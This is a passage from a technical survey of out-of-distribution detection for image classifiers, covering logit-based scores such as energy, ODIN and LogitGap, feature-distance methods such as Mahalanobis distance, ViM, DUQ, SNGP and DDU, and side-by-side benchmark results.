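Liu and colleagues compare a CIFAR-10 image and an SVHN image with top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 and negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11. The larger gap in energy is less persuasive than it looks, because a threshold of 0.995 on the probability also separates the two images. AUROC ignores the size of the gap, so the energy score has an advantage only when it orders images differently than the probability does.

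In the tests in "Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection", the energy score often detected OOD inputs better than the softmax probability did. With a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it lowered the average FPR95 over six OOD datasets from 51.0% to 33.0%, slightly better than ODIN's 35.7%. On CIFAR-100, the average FPR95 fell from 80.4% to 73.6%. The average AUROC on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on SVHN (0.919 to 0.910) and textures (0.885 to 0.852).

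The three scores that need no tuning are closely related, because

−E(x) = f_max − log max p(y|x)

The last term lies between 0 and log K, so with ten classes the negative energy exceeds the maximum logit by at most 2.3. When one class dominates, the two are nearly equal. Oddly, if two inputs have the same top logit, the one with the less confident prediction counts as more familiar under the energy score but less familiar under the softmax probability.

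Which of these is right seems to vary by network. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025) treats each score as the maximum logit plus or minus a term for the other logits. Subtracting the term worked better for a ResNet-50, adding it worked better for MobileNetV3, and the maximum logit alone worked best for a Swin Transformer. A general link between energy and density should not depend so much on the architecture.

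### What training leaves free

The logits (3, −5, −6) in the example are (10, 2, 1) with 7 subtracted from each. The classification loss, cross-entropy, cannot distinguish them. For an input with label y, it is

−f_y + log Σ exp(f_i)

Adding any function c(x) to every logit lowers the first term by c(x) and raises the second by the same amount, so the loss doesn't change for any input or label. The predictions don't change either, but the energy becomes E(x) − c(x).

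Since c can be any function, the energy can be too. Setting c(x) = E(x) makes the new energy zero for every input. Setting c(x) = E(x) + log s(x), for any positive function s, makes the exponential of the negative new energy equal to s(x). A classifier of cats and dogs could therefore rate airplanes as more typical than any cat or dog, with no change in its accuracy or loss. Grathwohl and colleagues call this an extra degree of freedom in the logits. Without JEM's additional training, a classifier's energy gives the density of the data only by coincidence.

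Liu and colleagues argue that cross-entropy nevertheless pushes down the energy of ID inputs. A small gradient step taken directly on the logits shows how far this is true. It changes each logit in proportion to 1 − p_i for the correct class and −p_i for the others. These changes add up to zero, so the mean logit stays where it was. The log-sum-exp changes in proportion to

p_y − Σ p_i²

Suppose the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so their squares sum to 0.46. If the first class is correct, the log-sum-exp rises in proportion to 0.14 and the energy falls. If the second is correct, the log-sum-exp falls in proportion to 0.16 and the energy rises. A network classifies most of its training images correctly by the end of training, so their energy probably falls. But this is a by-product of how gradient descent reduces the loss, and it doesn't determine what happens to the energy of an airplane.

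The mean logit is even less constrained. In the last layer, gradient descent changes the class weight vectors by amounts that sum to zero, so their average keeps its random initial value, apart from the effect of weight decay. The mean logit is the dot product of this average with the trained features, plus a constant.

Energy still detects many OOD inputs, most likely because they produce shorter feature vectors. Nguyen, Lu and colleagues noted in their work on dropout that unfamiliar images tend to activate a network less strongly. If the last layer has no constant terms, halving the feature vector h halves every logit, so (10, 2, 1) becomes (5, 1, 0.5) and the negative energy drops from 10.0 to 5.0. The score then measures how strongly an input activates the features of some known class, so an unfamiliar input with strong cat features would also get a low energy.

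A comparison with JEM supports this reading. If energy worked because it approximated the density, training it to do so should have helped. JEM was trained this way, but its density had an AUROC of only 0.67 against both SVHN and CIFAR-100, compared with 0.91 and 0.87 for the energy of Liu and colleagues' ordinary classifier. The networks also differed in other ways.

Training can also set the free shift deliberately. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their classifier with a loss that penalized ID images with energy above one limit and OOD training images with energy below another. This reduced the average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 to 3.3%, compared with 8.5% for Outlier Exposure using the same OOD images. However, fine-tuning loses the main advantage of the energy score, which is that it needs neither retraining nor OOD data.

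The shift causes particular trouble in graphs, where some detectors average each node's energy with its neighbours'. In *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2024) note that a large shift at one node can distort the scores of the nodes around it. They added two training penalties. One evens out the lengths of the logit vectors, and the other limits the common shift by evening out the vectors' sums. Together, the penalties reduced the FPR95 from 73% to 26% on a citation network with altered links as the OOD data.

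*TriScore* (2026) corrects a different offset. Some classes have larger logits than others on average across ID data, so the method subtracts each class's mean ID logit before computing the energy. This removes a constant for each class, but not a shift c(x) that varies from input to input.

Classifiers that allow several labels per image turn each logit into a separate yes-or-no probability, with a logit of 0 meaning 50%. Adding the same constant to every logit therefore changes their loss, which it doesn't do with a softmax. Because the level of the logits is meaningful here, the maximum logit may be a better score in this setting, where Hendrycks and colleagues found that it reached AUROCs of 0.91 and 0.90 on two datasets. Applying a softmax to the same logits lowered the second AUROC by nearly 0.20.

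### ODIN at high temperature

The softmax probability doesn't depend on the shift at any temperature, and neither does ODIN. To see what ODIN's temperature does, leave out the input change and write the reciprocal of the score as

1/S(x; T) = Σ exp(−(f_max − f_i)/T)

When T is much larger than the differences between logits, each exponential is close to 1 − (f_max − f_i)/T. If f̄ is the mean of all K logits, summing gives

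1/S(x; T) ≈ K − K(f_max − f̄)/T

and therefore

S(x; T) ≈ (1/K) (1 + (f_max − f̄)/T)

K and T are the same for every input, so the score ranks inputs by f_max − f̄, the top logit minus the mean logit. This difference is 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 for the dog and 7 − 4 = 3 for the unfamiliar picture. A high temperature thus corrects the ranking given by the ordinary softmax probability.

Liang, Li and Srikant attribute the improvement to the next term of the expansion, which contains the squared differences and lowers the score. ID images tend to have larger squared differences because, for example, a dog resembles a cat but not a truck. Raising T shrinks this term faster than the first one. Detection stopped improving above a temperature of about 100, as expected once the first term determines the ranking.

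The input change fits into the same formula. At high temperature, ODIN ranks inputs by approximately

g(x) + ε ‖∇ₓ g(x)‖₁, with g(x) = f_max − f̄

Suppose two images of 3,072 values both have g = 8, but their gradients' absolute values average 1 for the first image and 0.5 for the second. With ε = 0.0012, the added terms are 3.7 and 1.8, which is enough to separate the images. The table compares the scores for the examples used so far, without the input change.

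| Logits | Top probability | Maximum logit | Negative energy | Top minus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 10 | 10.0 | 5.7 |
| (3, −5, −6) | 0.9995 | 3 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Dog: (10, 8, −4, −4) | 0.88 | 10 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| Unfamiliar: (7, 3, 3, 3) | 0.95 | 7 | 7.1 | 3.0 |

Temperature has a very different effect on the energy score. For large T, the negative energy is approximately T log K + f̄, so it ranks inputs by the mean logit f̄, which training constrains least. This explains why Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures made their score worse.

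### LogitGap

Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, propose a score called LogitGap, the top logit minus the average of the others:

(1/(K − 1)) Σ (f_max − f_i)

The sum runs over the classes other than the predicted one. The score equals K/(K − 1) times f_max − f̄, so it ranks inputs exactly as the softmax score does in the limit of high temperature. Liang, Li and Srikant had already used the same quantity in 2017 to explain why ODIN works.

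The case for LogitGap is that OOD inputs often have a lower top logit and higher other logits. For a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the top logit averaged 9.0 on ID images and 5.5 on SVHN, while the other logits averaged −0.1 and 0.8. Subtracting the average of the other logits from the top logit widens the difference between the two datasets from 3.5 to 4.5. The subtraction matters more for CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, which can classify an image by comparing it with the names of the classes. In one version of CLIP, the top logit was only 2.1 lower for textures than for ImageNet pictures, but the other logits were 1.6 higher. Subtraction removes the rise shared by all the logits for textures and widens the difference to 3.7.

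LogitGap's new feature is that it can average over only the N largest logits. With a thousand classes, most have almost nothing to do with a given image, and their logits add noise. Liang, Hou and colleagues set N to 20% of the number of classes or choose it with up to 100 ID images and artificial OOD examples, which they make by mixing the features of ID images and adding noise. If N is too small, the ranking can be wrong again. With N = 2, the dog scores 10 − 8 = 2 and the unfamiliar picture scores 7 − 3 = 4. In their tests on 100 ImageNet classes, N worked best between 20% and 50% of the classes.

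The table gives averages over three OOD datasets for CLIP with ImageNet as ID data, and over six for the ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10.

| Score | CLIP, AUROC | CLIP, FPR95 | CIFAR-10, AUROC | CIFAR-10, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.772 | 78.8% | 0.898 | 37.2% |
| Maximum logit | 0.770 | 77.5% | 0.899 | 48.2% |
| Energy | 0.748 | 81.6% | 0.900 | 48.3% |
| ODIN | not tested | not tested | 0.863 | 63.8% |
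| LogitGap, N at 20% for CLIP | 0.792 | 75.2% | 0.906 | 34.9% |

LogitGap had the best averages, though its lead over the softmax probability on CIFAR-10 was less than one point of AUROC. The gain was clearer when the ID and OOD classes were chosen to be similar. With ten ImageNet classes as ID data and twenty related ones as OOD data, automatic selection of N lowered CLIP's FPR95 from 6.4% to 3.0%.

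The older scores ranked differently than in earlier work. On CIFAR-10, energy's FPR95 was 11 points higher than the softmax probability's, whereas Liu and colleagues had found it 18 points lower with another network. ODIN came last. Its poor result probably comes from its change to the input, because a high temperature alone would give nearly the same ranking as LogitGap with all the logits. However, the choice of N might also account for much of the difference.

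Liang, Hou and colleagues also state a theorem that LogitGap's FPR is no higher than the softmax score's whenever the temperature exceeds 2(K − 1), and they say its advantage grows with temperature. The expansion above contradicts the second claim. If LogitGap uses all the logits, the two scores' rankings become identical as the temperature rises, so the advantage must shrink to zero. The proof also doesn't require the two scores' thresholds to accept the same share of ID inputs, which is necessary for comparing FPR95.

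A second theorem is meant to explain why OOD inputs have higher logits for the classes the network doesn't predict. It covers two classes and assumes that the features of OOD inputs lie, on average, between the two class means. The result follows easily from that assumption, because an input halfway between cats and dogs has some evidence for each. But the airplane's features need not lie there. If it activates the cat features strongly and the dog features weakly, its logits are as sharply peaked as those of an ordinary cat, and LogitGap accepts it too.

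## What does distance in feature space assume about the data?

The last layer of a classifier turns hundreds of features into one logit per class, so inputs with very different features can have the same logits. A score computed from the features themselves can still separate such inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the best-known score of this kind. They ran the training set through a finished classifier, collected the features and fitted one Gaussian to each class. Each class c has its own mean, μ_c, but all classes share one covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how training features vary around their class means. The squared Mahalanobis distance from an input's features h to class c is

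d_c²(h) = (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and the score is the smallest of these distances with its sign reversed.

The covariance matters because some features vary much more than others. For example, if two uncorrelated features have variances 4 and 0.25 and the class mean is (0, 0), the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in Euclidean distance. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 2²/4 = 1 and 2²/0.25 = 16, because the first point is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four.

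The log-density of class c's Gaussian at h is −d_c²(h)/2 plus a constant, which is the same for every class because the classes share a covariance. The score therefore ranks inputs by their highest density under any class's Gaussian. It models a density of features, p(h), with one Gaussian per class.

Like a density over pixels, the density over features is highest where inputs almost never land. A vector exactly at a class mean has distance 0. With 640 features and a perfect fit, an ordinary input's squared distance to its own class mean averages 640.

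### Class Gaussians and softmax

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussians by a link to the softmax classifier. If class c has prior probability π_c, then up to a constant

log π_c p(h|c) = −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h + μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹h − ½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels when Bayes' rule divides by the sum over classes. The remaining terms are linear in h and are the logits of a softmax layer with weights Σ⁻¹μ_c and biases −½ μ_cᵀΣ⁻¹μ_c + log π_c. So if the features of each class are Gaussian with a shared covariance, a softmax layer can compute the exact class probabilities.

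From this, Lee and colleagues inferred that the features of a trained softmax classifier "might" be Gaussian too. But the converse is false. A softmax layer specifies only p(c|h), which is compatible with any density p(h), because one can always set p(h|c) = p(c|h) p(h)/p(c). For example, if a single feature is Gaussian in each of two equally common classes, with means −1 and 1 and variance 1, the probability of the second class is 1/(1 + e^(−2h)). If the feature is instead uniform overall between −3 and 3, with the same label probabilities, the same softmax layer is still exactly right, so training on labels can't distinguish the two cases. Yet the second class now has density 1/(3(1 + e^(−2h))), which rises from left to right and stops abruptly at 3.

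As evidence for the Gaussians, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance, which was about as accurate as the softmax layer. But the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h cancels in this comparison too. The test shows that the means and the covariance place the boundaries between classes well, but it gives little evidence about how density falls away from the classes, which an OOD score depends on.

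### Several layers, altered inputs and tuning

The published method has two further parts. The first makes a small change to the input, as in ODIN, moving every pixel value by ε in the direction that reduces the distance to the nearest class. The second computes a distance at several layers and takes a weighted sum of the results. Earlier layers can help because they retain details that later layers discard. Lee and colleagues measured the contribution of each part for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN.

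| Score | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.899 | 68% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 13% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last features only | 0.939 | 45% |
| With altered inputs | 0.983 | 8% |
| With several layers | 0.984 | 9% |
| With both | 0.991 | 4% |

The distance alone beat the softmax probability but not ODIN. The rest of the improvement came from the extras, which needed OOD data. For each pair of datasets, Lee and colleagues used 1,000 ID and 1,000 OOD images to choose ε and to fit the layer weights by logistic regression. The weights therefore come from a small classifier trained to recognize the same OOD dataset that the method is tested on.

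They also tried tuning on ID images altered to fool the classifier instead of on OOD data. On many dataset pairs, detection was only slightly worse. But for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC against SVHN fell from 0.984 to 0.844, and the share of SVHN images accepted at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images rose from 8% to 58%. ODIN's AUROC fell further, from 0.939 to 0.720.

A weighted sum of layer scores also ignores how the layers vary together. Suppose two layers each supply one feature with mean 0 and variance 1, and the features have a correlation of 0.9. Adding the layers' squared distances gives both (2, 2) and (2, −2) a score of 4 + 4 = 8. With a joint covariance, the squared distances are 4.2 and 80, because training inputs almost never have a high value in one layer and a low one in the other. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) therefore joins the features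 of several layers into one long vector and fits a single covariance to it. It chooses the layers using only ID data, by finding where in the network the features' variation narrows most sharply to a few directions, but the user still has to set the number of layers.

### Directions that all classes share

Most later work uses only the last layer of features, and it first addressed near-OOD data. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) examined a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as OOD data. They split the squared distance into a sum over uncorrelated directions. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class means than CIFAR-100 images. The two datasets had similar distances in the remaining directions, which still made up much of the total.

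A simple calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose one class has 640 uncorrelated features with variance 1, and OOD inputs differ only in the first feature, where their mean is 5 standard deviations away. That feature alone separates the groups with an AUROC above 0.999. The shift adds 25 on average to the full squared distance, but random variation across all the features gives that distance a standard deviation of 36 for ID inputs, so the AUROC drops to about 0.69.

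The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background term:

d_c²(h) − d₀²(h)

Here d₀² is the squared distance under a single background Gaussian fitted to all the training features without their labels. In directions that don't distinguish the classes, this Gaussian is almost the same as the class Gaussians, so the two terms nearly cancel. In directions that do distinguish them, the background variance is much larger because it includes the differences between classes, so most of the class distance remains after the subtraction. The result is the log of a likelihood ratio, apart from a constant and a factor of −2, so this method applies the likelihood-ratio correction for pixel densities to features.

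On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above the 0.801 of the maximum softmax probability. Its benefit is clearer with a classifier of bacterial DNA. Between early and late training, the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%, but the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance's AUROC rose over the same period, to 0.690.

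The relative distance can lose its advantage when a large pretrained network is fine-tuned on the ID classes. Ren, Fort and colleagues tested a vision transformer on CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 and found AUROCs of 0.672 for the plain distance and 0.799 for the relative one before fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, and 0.944 and 0.931 after. They suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the directions that don't distinguish classes, which leaves little for the background term to correct.

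The subtraction that helps detect near-OOD data can also hide some far-OOD data. If an input lies 50 standard deviations from the mean in a shared direction, that deviation adds 2,500 to the plain squared distance but almost nothing to the relative one. Which directions matter depends on the OOD inputs, and Li, Lu and colleagues object that, with the relative distance, these directions must be guessed from ID covariances alone.

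### Features of unequal length

In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) asked why the plain distance works well on some ImageNet classifiers and badly on others that are just as accurate. On NINCO, a set of photographs from classes outside ImageNet, the distance had an FPR95 of 31.3% with one vision transformer and 58.2% with SwinV2, a slightly more accurate network.

They checked the Gaussian assumption directly. High-dimensional Gaussian vectors have nearly constant length, but the lengths of SwinV2's feature vectors varied far more than its fitted Gaussians implied, both within and between classes. The features also had many more extreme values than a Gaussian would, and their covariances differed considerably between classes. The vision transformer's features came close to meeting both assumptions, that each class is Gaussian and that all classes share the same covariance.

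On SwinV2, inputs with short feature vectors got small Mahalanobis distances whether they were ID or OOD. A shared covariance can produce this error if classes with long feature vectors also spread out more. Suppose two equally common classes have variances of 0.25 and 4 along some direction, so the shared variance is 2.125. A point 2 away from the mean of the tighter class has a squared distance of 16 under that class's own variance but 1.9 under the shared one, so an OOD input at that point would seem to be ID.

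This also explains the earlier finding that the method sometimes accepts plain black or single-coloured images. Such images activate the network weakly and so produce short feature vectors, which the energy score tends to reject but the Mahalanobis distance can accept.

Müller and Hein's remedy, Mahalanobis++, divides every feature vector by its length, both before fitting the means and covariance and at test time, so (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8). On SwinV2, this more than halved a measure of how much the class covariances differed from the shared one, and it reduced the FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%. The plain distance failed on ten of 17 kinds of simple synthetic image, while the new version failed on none. Mahalanobis++ helped 41 of the 44 ImageNet classifiers they tried. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers whose feature lengths were already well behaved.

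Rescaling the features to length 1 makes the Gaussian fit better, but they still aren't Gaussian, since they all lie on a sphere. It also discards their original length, so if an OOD input's features point in the same direction as a cat's but are shorter, Mahalanobis++ gives both inputs the same score.

### Nearest neighbours and ViM

A nearest-neighbour detector doesn't require choosing a shape for the classes. It stores the training features and scores an input by its distance to the closest ones, often the k-th closest. This works even if a class consists of two clusters, say at −3 and 3 along some direction. A single Gaussian would have its mean at 0 and treat that point as the most typical, even though the nearest training features are about 3 away.

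The score still depends on p(h). If the k-th neighbour of h is at distance r, then a ball of radius r around h contains k training examples. Dividing their share of the training set by the ball's volume gives a standard estimate of the density, so a larger r means a lower estimate. The flows on features described earlier also replace the Gaussian with a more flexible density estimate, but they require training another network.

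As Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*, the drawback is that the detector can't reduce the training set to a fixed-size summary. A million vectors of 1,024 features take up about 4 GB at four bytes per number, while 1,000 class means and a shared covariance take up about 8 MB. As a compromise, their method divides each class into clusters and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored activation in each cluster. It then counts how many of a new input's values fall outside those ranges.

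Fewer assumptions don't guarantee better detection. Müller and Hein also rescaled the features for their nearest-neighbour detector, but Mahalanobis++ had a lower average FPR95 on all 44 ImageNet classifiers. This may be because even a million points are sparse in 1,024 dimensions, so a rough global description of the covariance can be more reliable than local distances.

ViM, short for virtual-logit matching, addresses a different fault, which is that feature distances ignore what the classifier concluded from the features. It first finds the directions in which training features vary most and measures how much of h lies outside them. It multiplies this leftover length, r, by a constant α that makes it comparable in size to the logits, and adds αr as the logit of an extra "unfamiliar" class. The score is that class's softmax probability:

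exp(αr) / (exp(αr) + Σ exp(f_i))

If two inputs both have logits (10, 2, 1), any score computed only from the logits is the same for both. If αr is 4 for the first and 12 for the second, ViM assigns them probabilities of 0.002 and 0.88 of being unfamiliar.

ViM ranks inputs by αr plus the energy at T = 1, so it combines a rough measure of feature density with a logit score. Like energy, it depends on the overall level of the logits, which cross-entropy does not constrain.

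### Training features to preserve distance

None of these repairs helps against feature collapse. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an example. An input has two values, x₁ and x₂, each drawn from a standard Gaussian, and the label depends only on the sign of x₁. The best classifier ignores x₂, so it can give (1, 1000) the same features as (1, 0), although (1, 1000) lies far outside the training data.

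Whether that is a mistake depends on what x₂ means. If it is a patient's blood measurement, a value of 1,000 should trigger a warning. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the classifier is right to ignore it. The labels don't determine which case applies, so a designer who wants the features to reflect changes in x₂ has to add a requirement to training.

van Amersfoort and colleagues call their method deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ). It replaces the softmax layer with one centre e_c per class and computes

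K_c = exp(−‖W_c h − e_c‖² / 2nσ²)

where W_c is a learned matrix, n is the length of e_c and σ sets the scale. The network predicts the class with the largest K_c and uses that value as its score. Unlike softmax probabilities, the K_c don't have to sum to one, so an airplane can be far from both cats and dogs.

Training pulls each image towards its class centre and away from the others, but this doesn't determine where unfamiliar images go. DUQ therefore penalizes the network when the gradient of the summed K_c with respect to the input has a length far from 1. Tiny changes to an image can change the output a lot when the gradient is long, which harms generalization, and the output hardly responds to the input when the gradient is near zero. In a two-dimensional test, penalizing only long gradients was not enough to make the network uncertain away from the data.

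The penalty is a weak safeguard against collapse. The summed K_c is a single number, so its gradient at an image of 3,072 values points in one direction, and the penalty does not limit collapse in the other 3,071 directions. Van Amersfoort and colleagues acknowledge this, call their explanation speculative and rely on the finding that the penalty works in practice.

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) constrains the whole feature extractor instead. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2020) derives what a classifier should predict to guard against the worst possible labels on OOD inputs. Under a common squared-error measure, it should mix its usual prediction with a uniform one, weighting the usual prediction by the probability that the input is ID. If a two-class network calls an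 airplane a cat with probability 0.98, and the airplane has a 10% chance of being ID, the mixture gives "cat" a probability of 0.1 × 0.98 + 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.55. To set these weights, the network needs some measure of how far an input is from the training data.

SNGP's output layer is an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel on the features, so its variance grows as the feature vector h moves away from the training features. Spectral normalization limits how much each residual block can stretch or squeeze distances, with the same bounds as in deep hybrid models. Too much stretching would make harmless pixel changes look like new content, and too much squeezing would erase new content before it reached the output layer.

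An ablation supports the claim that spectral normalization and the Gaussian process are both necessary. For a network trained on CIFAR-100 and tested with CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the AUPR was 0.745 for an ordinary classifier, 0.745 with spectral normalization alone, 0.746 with the Gaussian process alone and 0.801 with both. Neither step helped by itself with SVHN as OOD data either. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, each step did help by itself, though less than the two together.

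However, the variance depends on the probabilities the network gives to training images as well as on distance. In the approximation, a training image reduces the variance around it in proportion to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the class in question. An image with p = 0.99 counts about a twenty-fifth as much as one with p = 0.5. The follow-up paper, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), says the aim is a practical way to make a network sensitive to distance, not an accurate Gaussian process posterior.

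The bounds also don't guarantee that distances are meaningful. Liu, Lin and colleagues define the bounds for a distance that reflects content, but limiting the weights limits how much the network stretches distances between pixel values. If a cat is moved a few pixels to the left, the new picture can be farther from the original in pixel values than a different picture with similar colours.

### Separating feature density from softmax entropy

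Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, asked whether the special output layers of DUQ and SNGP were necessary. Their method, DDU, trains an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalization. Afterwards it fits one Gaussian per class to the features, as Lee and colleagues did, but gives each class its own covariance. The score is the density

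q(h) = Σ q(c) q(h|c)

where q(c) is the share of training examples in class c. Against SVHN, with CIFAR-10 as ID data, this density had an AUROC of 0.979, compared with 0.940 for SNGP and 0.937 for DUQ. Against CIFAR-100, DDU and SNGP were almost equal (0.913 and 0.911).

Giving each class its own covariance matrix accounts for some classes being tight and others broad, but it needs much more data. With 640 features, each matrix has 205,120 distinct entries. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, too few to estimate an invertible matrix without some adjustment. According to Müller and Hein, nobody has yet made mixtures with separate covariances work as post-hoc detectors at ImageNet scale.

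DDU uses feature density to judge whether an input is familiar and softmax entropy to judge whether a familiar input is ambiguous. A blurred photograph that could show a cat or a dog should have high density and high entropy, so the system can report that either label is plausible. If a photograph of an airplane has low density, its entropy doesn't matter, because neither label applies.

The fitted Gaussians also define label probabilities through Bayes' rule, but Mukhoti and colleagues show that a single model generally cannot both estimate feature density and predict labels well. The parameters that best describe where the features lie usually differ from those that best predict the labels, and hybrid models must choose a weight λ because of the same conflict. In a synthetic example with 4% wrong labels, Gaussians fitted to each class gave an ambiguous point almost no label uncertainty.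 DDU avoids the conflict by using the Gaussians only for density and leaving the softmax layer as trained to predict labels. DUQ does not separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, since an ambiguous image between two class centres can be as far from both as an unfamiliar one. The software library *probly* (2026) accordingly provides two separate measures for DDU and a single total for DUQ.

To test the separation, Mukhoti and colleagues mixed ordinary MNIST digits with ambiguous ones and used clothing images as OOD data. Softmax entropy was high for ambiguous digits and unpredictable for clothing. Feature density separated clothing from digits but didn't distinguish ambiguous digits from clear ones. They then used each measure to choose which images to label from a pool with 60 ambiguous digits for every clear one. Choosing by low density gave 70% accuracy after 240 labels, while choosing by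 high entropy never got much above 50% because it kept selecting digits nobody could label reliably.

Mukhoti and colleagues describe low feature density as epistemic uncertainty, because adding similar examples to the training set would raise the density. Distributional uncertainty is the better name here, because low density shows that few training examples had similar features and doesn't measure whether plausible settings of the weights disagree. Density also has an advantage over mutual information, since it can stay low at an airplane's features no matter how many cats and dogs the network is trained on.

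The evidence for the training constraint itself is less clear. The densities of clothing and digit images overlapped in two older networks, LeNet and VGG-16, but both networks lacked residual connections and spectral normalization. Mukhoti and colleagues acknowledge that residual connections alone may explain part of the difference. In Schlumbom's replication of the deep hybrid model, spectral normalization with a loose limit made no visible difference.

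Even a perfect estimate of p(h) can use only the information the features retain. When Li, Lu and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, the features of dog images fell among those of cats, because the training labels had not required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. Limits on squeezing may preserve some of this detail, but ordinary classification training does not reward keeping it.

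## Which methods do best when tested side by side?

Most of the figures so far come from papers that each used their own trained classifiers and OOD data, so a gap between two methods may come from differences in the experiments. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark and its software remove much of this problem by supplying trained classifiers and fixed sets of images, so every post-hoc method scores the same inputs with the same network.

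Each comparison uses CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet or a 200-class subset of ImageNet as the ID dataset. Methods that need statistics, such as class means, compute them from the training images. Any adjustable constants are set using a validation set that contains both ID and OOD images. Each method then scores the ID test images and several OOD test sets. The software reports AUROC and FPR95 for each OOD set, along with their averages over the near-OOD and far-OOD groups.

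For ImageNet, the near-OOD group consists of SSB-hard and NINCO. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from classes that are easy to confuse with ImageNet's own. NINCO has 5,879 images, each inspected to make sure it contains no ImageNet object, because earlier test sets often did. The far-OOD group consists of iNaturalist, the textures dataset and OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs.

### ImageNet results for two architectures

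Yahiaoui and colleagues compared their bounding-box method with other methods, using figures from the OpenOOD leaderboard and the papers that introduced each method. The table gives average AUROCs for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. ASH and SCALE rescale a network's activations before computing the energy score, and ASH also sets many of them to zero.

| Method | ResNet-50, far | ResNet-50, near | ViT, far | ViT, near |
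|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.852 | 0.760 | 0.860 | 0.735 |
| ODIN | 0.895 | 0.748 | not reported | not reported |
| Maximum logit | 0.896 | 0.765 | 0.835 | 0.683 |
| Energy | 0.895 | 0.759 | 0.790 | 0.624 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.742 | 0.554 | 0.926 | 0.790 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.864 | 0.770 | 0.926 | 0.801 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.902 | 0.711 | 0.908 | 0.741 |
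| ViM | 0.927 | 0.721 | 0.928 | 0.770 |
| ASH | 0.957 | 0.782 | 0.516 | 0.532 |
| SCALE | 0.965 | 0.814 | not reported | not reported |
| Bounding boxes | 0.951 | 0.786 | 0.920 | 0.823 |

ODIN, the maximum logit and energy perform almost equally well with ResNet-50 on far-OOD data, scoring about 0.04 higher than the softmax probability. They have no such lead on near-OOD data. Nearest neighbours and ViM also beat the softmax probability on far-OOD data but do worse than it on near-OOD data.

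Changing the network changes the ranking much more. Mahalanobis distance comes last with ResNet-50 but is within 0.002 of the best far-OOD result with the transformer. Energy gets worse with the transformer, as its far-OOD FPR95 rises from 38% to 85%, and ASH falls from near the top to chance. Müller and Hein found that the assumptions behind Mahalanobis distance held well for some transformers' features and badly for other networks', which may explain its result here. Of the older methods, relative Mahalanobis distance is the safest choice in this table because it never falls far behind.

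The averages also hide large differences between OOD datasets, and a method that does better on one can do much worse on another. With ResNet-50, Mahalanobis distance has a slightly higher AUROC than energy on textures (0.898 against 0.887) but a far lower one on iNaturalist's photographs of plants (0.637 against 0.906).

### Dependence on the training recipe

The two networks in the table differ in both architecture and training. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) isolated the effect of training by comparing 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. The recipes included altered or blended images, images designed to fool the network, contrastive learning and longer training schedules. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on every network and tested them on the five OOD datasets above, plus MNIST, FashionMNIST and a set of synthetic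 images.

They then used an analysis of variance to divide the variation in AUROC among its possible causes. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of it. The interaction between training recipe and detector came second, with 21%, well above the share of either the recipe or the detector alone. This interaction means that the best detector depends on the recipe. Suppose one detector has AUROCs of 0.9 and 0.7 on two networks trained with different recipes, and another has 0.7 and 0.9. Each detector and each network averages 0.8, but the right pairing scores 0.2 higher than the wrong one.

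Training therefore matters a great deal, mostly because it changes which score works. When Krumpl and colleagues left out near-OOD data, on which all the detectors struggle, the interaction's share rose to 33%. These percentages might differ for a collection of only ordinary networks, since this one includes a network whose ImageNet accuracy is below 55%.

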